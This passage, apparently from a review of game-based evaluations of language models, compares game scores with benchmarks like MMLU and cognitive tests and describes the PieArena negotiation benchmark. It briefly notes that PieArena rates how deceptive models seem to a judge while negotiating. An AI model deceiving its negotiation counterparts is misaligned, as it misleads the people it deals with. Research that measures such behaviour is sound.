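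The games separated the models better than the question sets did. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, for example, had similar scores on the question sets but very different scores in several games. This doesn't prove that games measure more, because differences in formatting errors can also separate models. Momentè and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing models that were reasonably good at following instructions.

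Tests of logical and causal reasoning correlated with both games and benchmarks such as MMLU, while tests of working memory and emotional intelligence correlated more with games. The emotional intelligence test had a Kendall's tau of 0.98 with Private/Shared, a game in which a model discusses a form with a partner and keeps track of what the partner already knows. Its tau with MMLU was 0.36.

The evidence on theory of mind is weaker. Scores on the theory-of-mind test correlated with one variant of Wordle at a tau of 0.69, but with two other games at only 0.25 and 0.33, about the same as with the question sets. Instruction following correlated with all five games for which the researchers report results, at 0.62 to 0.76, so some of the apparent social skill may just be an ability to follow rules. The researchers computed 84 correlations from only eight models, and about four would pass the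 usual significance test by chance if nothing were related. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative and warn that tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in language models.

Game scores also overlap with general ability. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior* (2025), older models with higher scores on four standard benchmarks generally got better prices in a buying and selling game, though the two rankings didn't match exactly. A game score is more informative if it predicts something that a general benchmark can't. Shadarevian and colleagues report that their betting-game ranking predicted performance in games the models hadn't seen, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, even after they accounted for general ability. But they built all these games with the same software, so shared prompts and formats may explain part of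 the agreement.

### Real negotiation and teamwork

*PieArena* (Zhu and Cui, 2026), the closest test to professional practice, uses negotiation cases from business school courses. Models negotiated with copies of themselves, other models and trained business students. The study also recorded students negotiating with each other. A representative frontier model did as well as the students or better. The benchmark separately reports how accurately models calculate, how well they follow instructions, and how deceptive they seem to a judge. Getting a good deal in one case doesn't show whether the other side would want to negotiate again.

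This is much better evidence about negotiation than a prisoner's dilemma score, but a course case is still a simulation with facts and payoffs written in advance. No study appears to have compared models' game scores with their results in deployed negotiation or teamwork. A company that already uses models to negotiate with suppliers could make that comparison by randomly assigning models with different scores to similar contracts, then comparing the prices and whether the suppliers delivered. A test of teamwork could randomly assign the models to similar projects and compare how much work each team finished.
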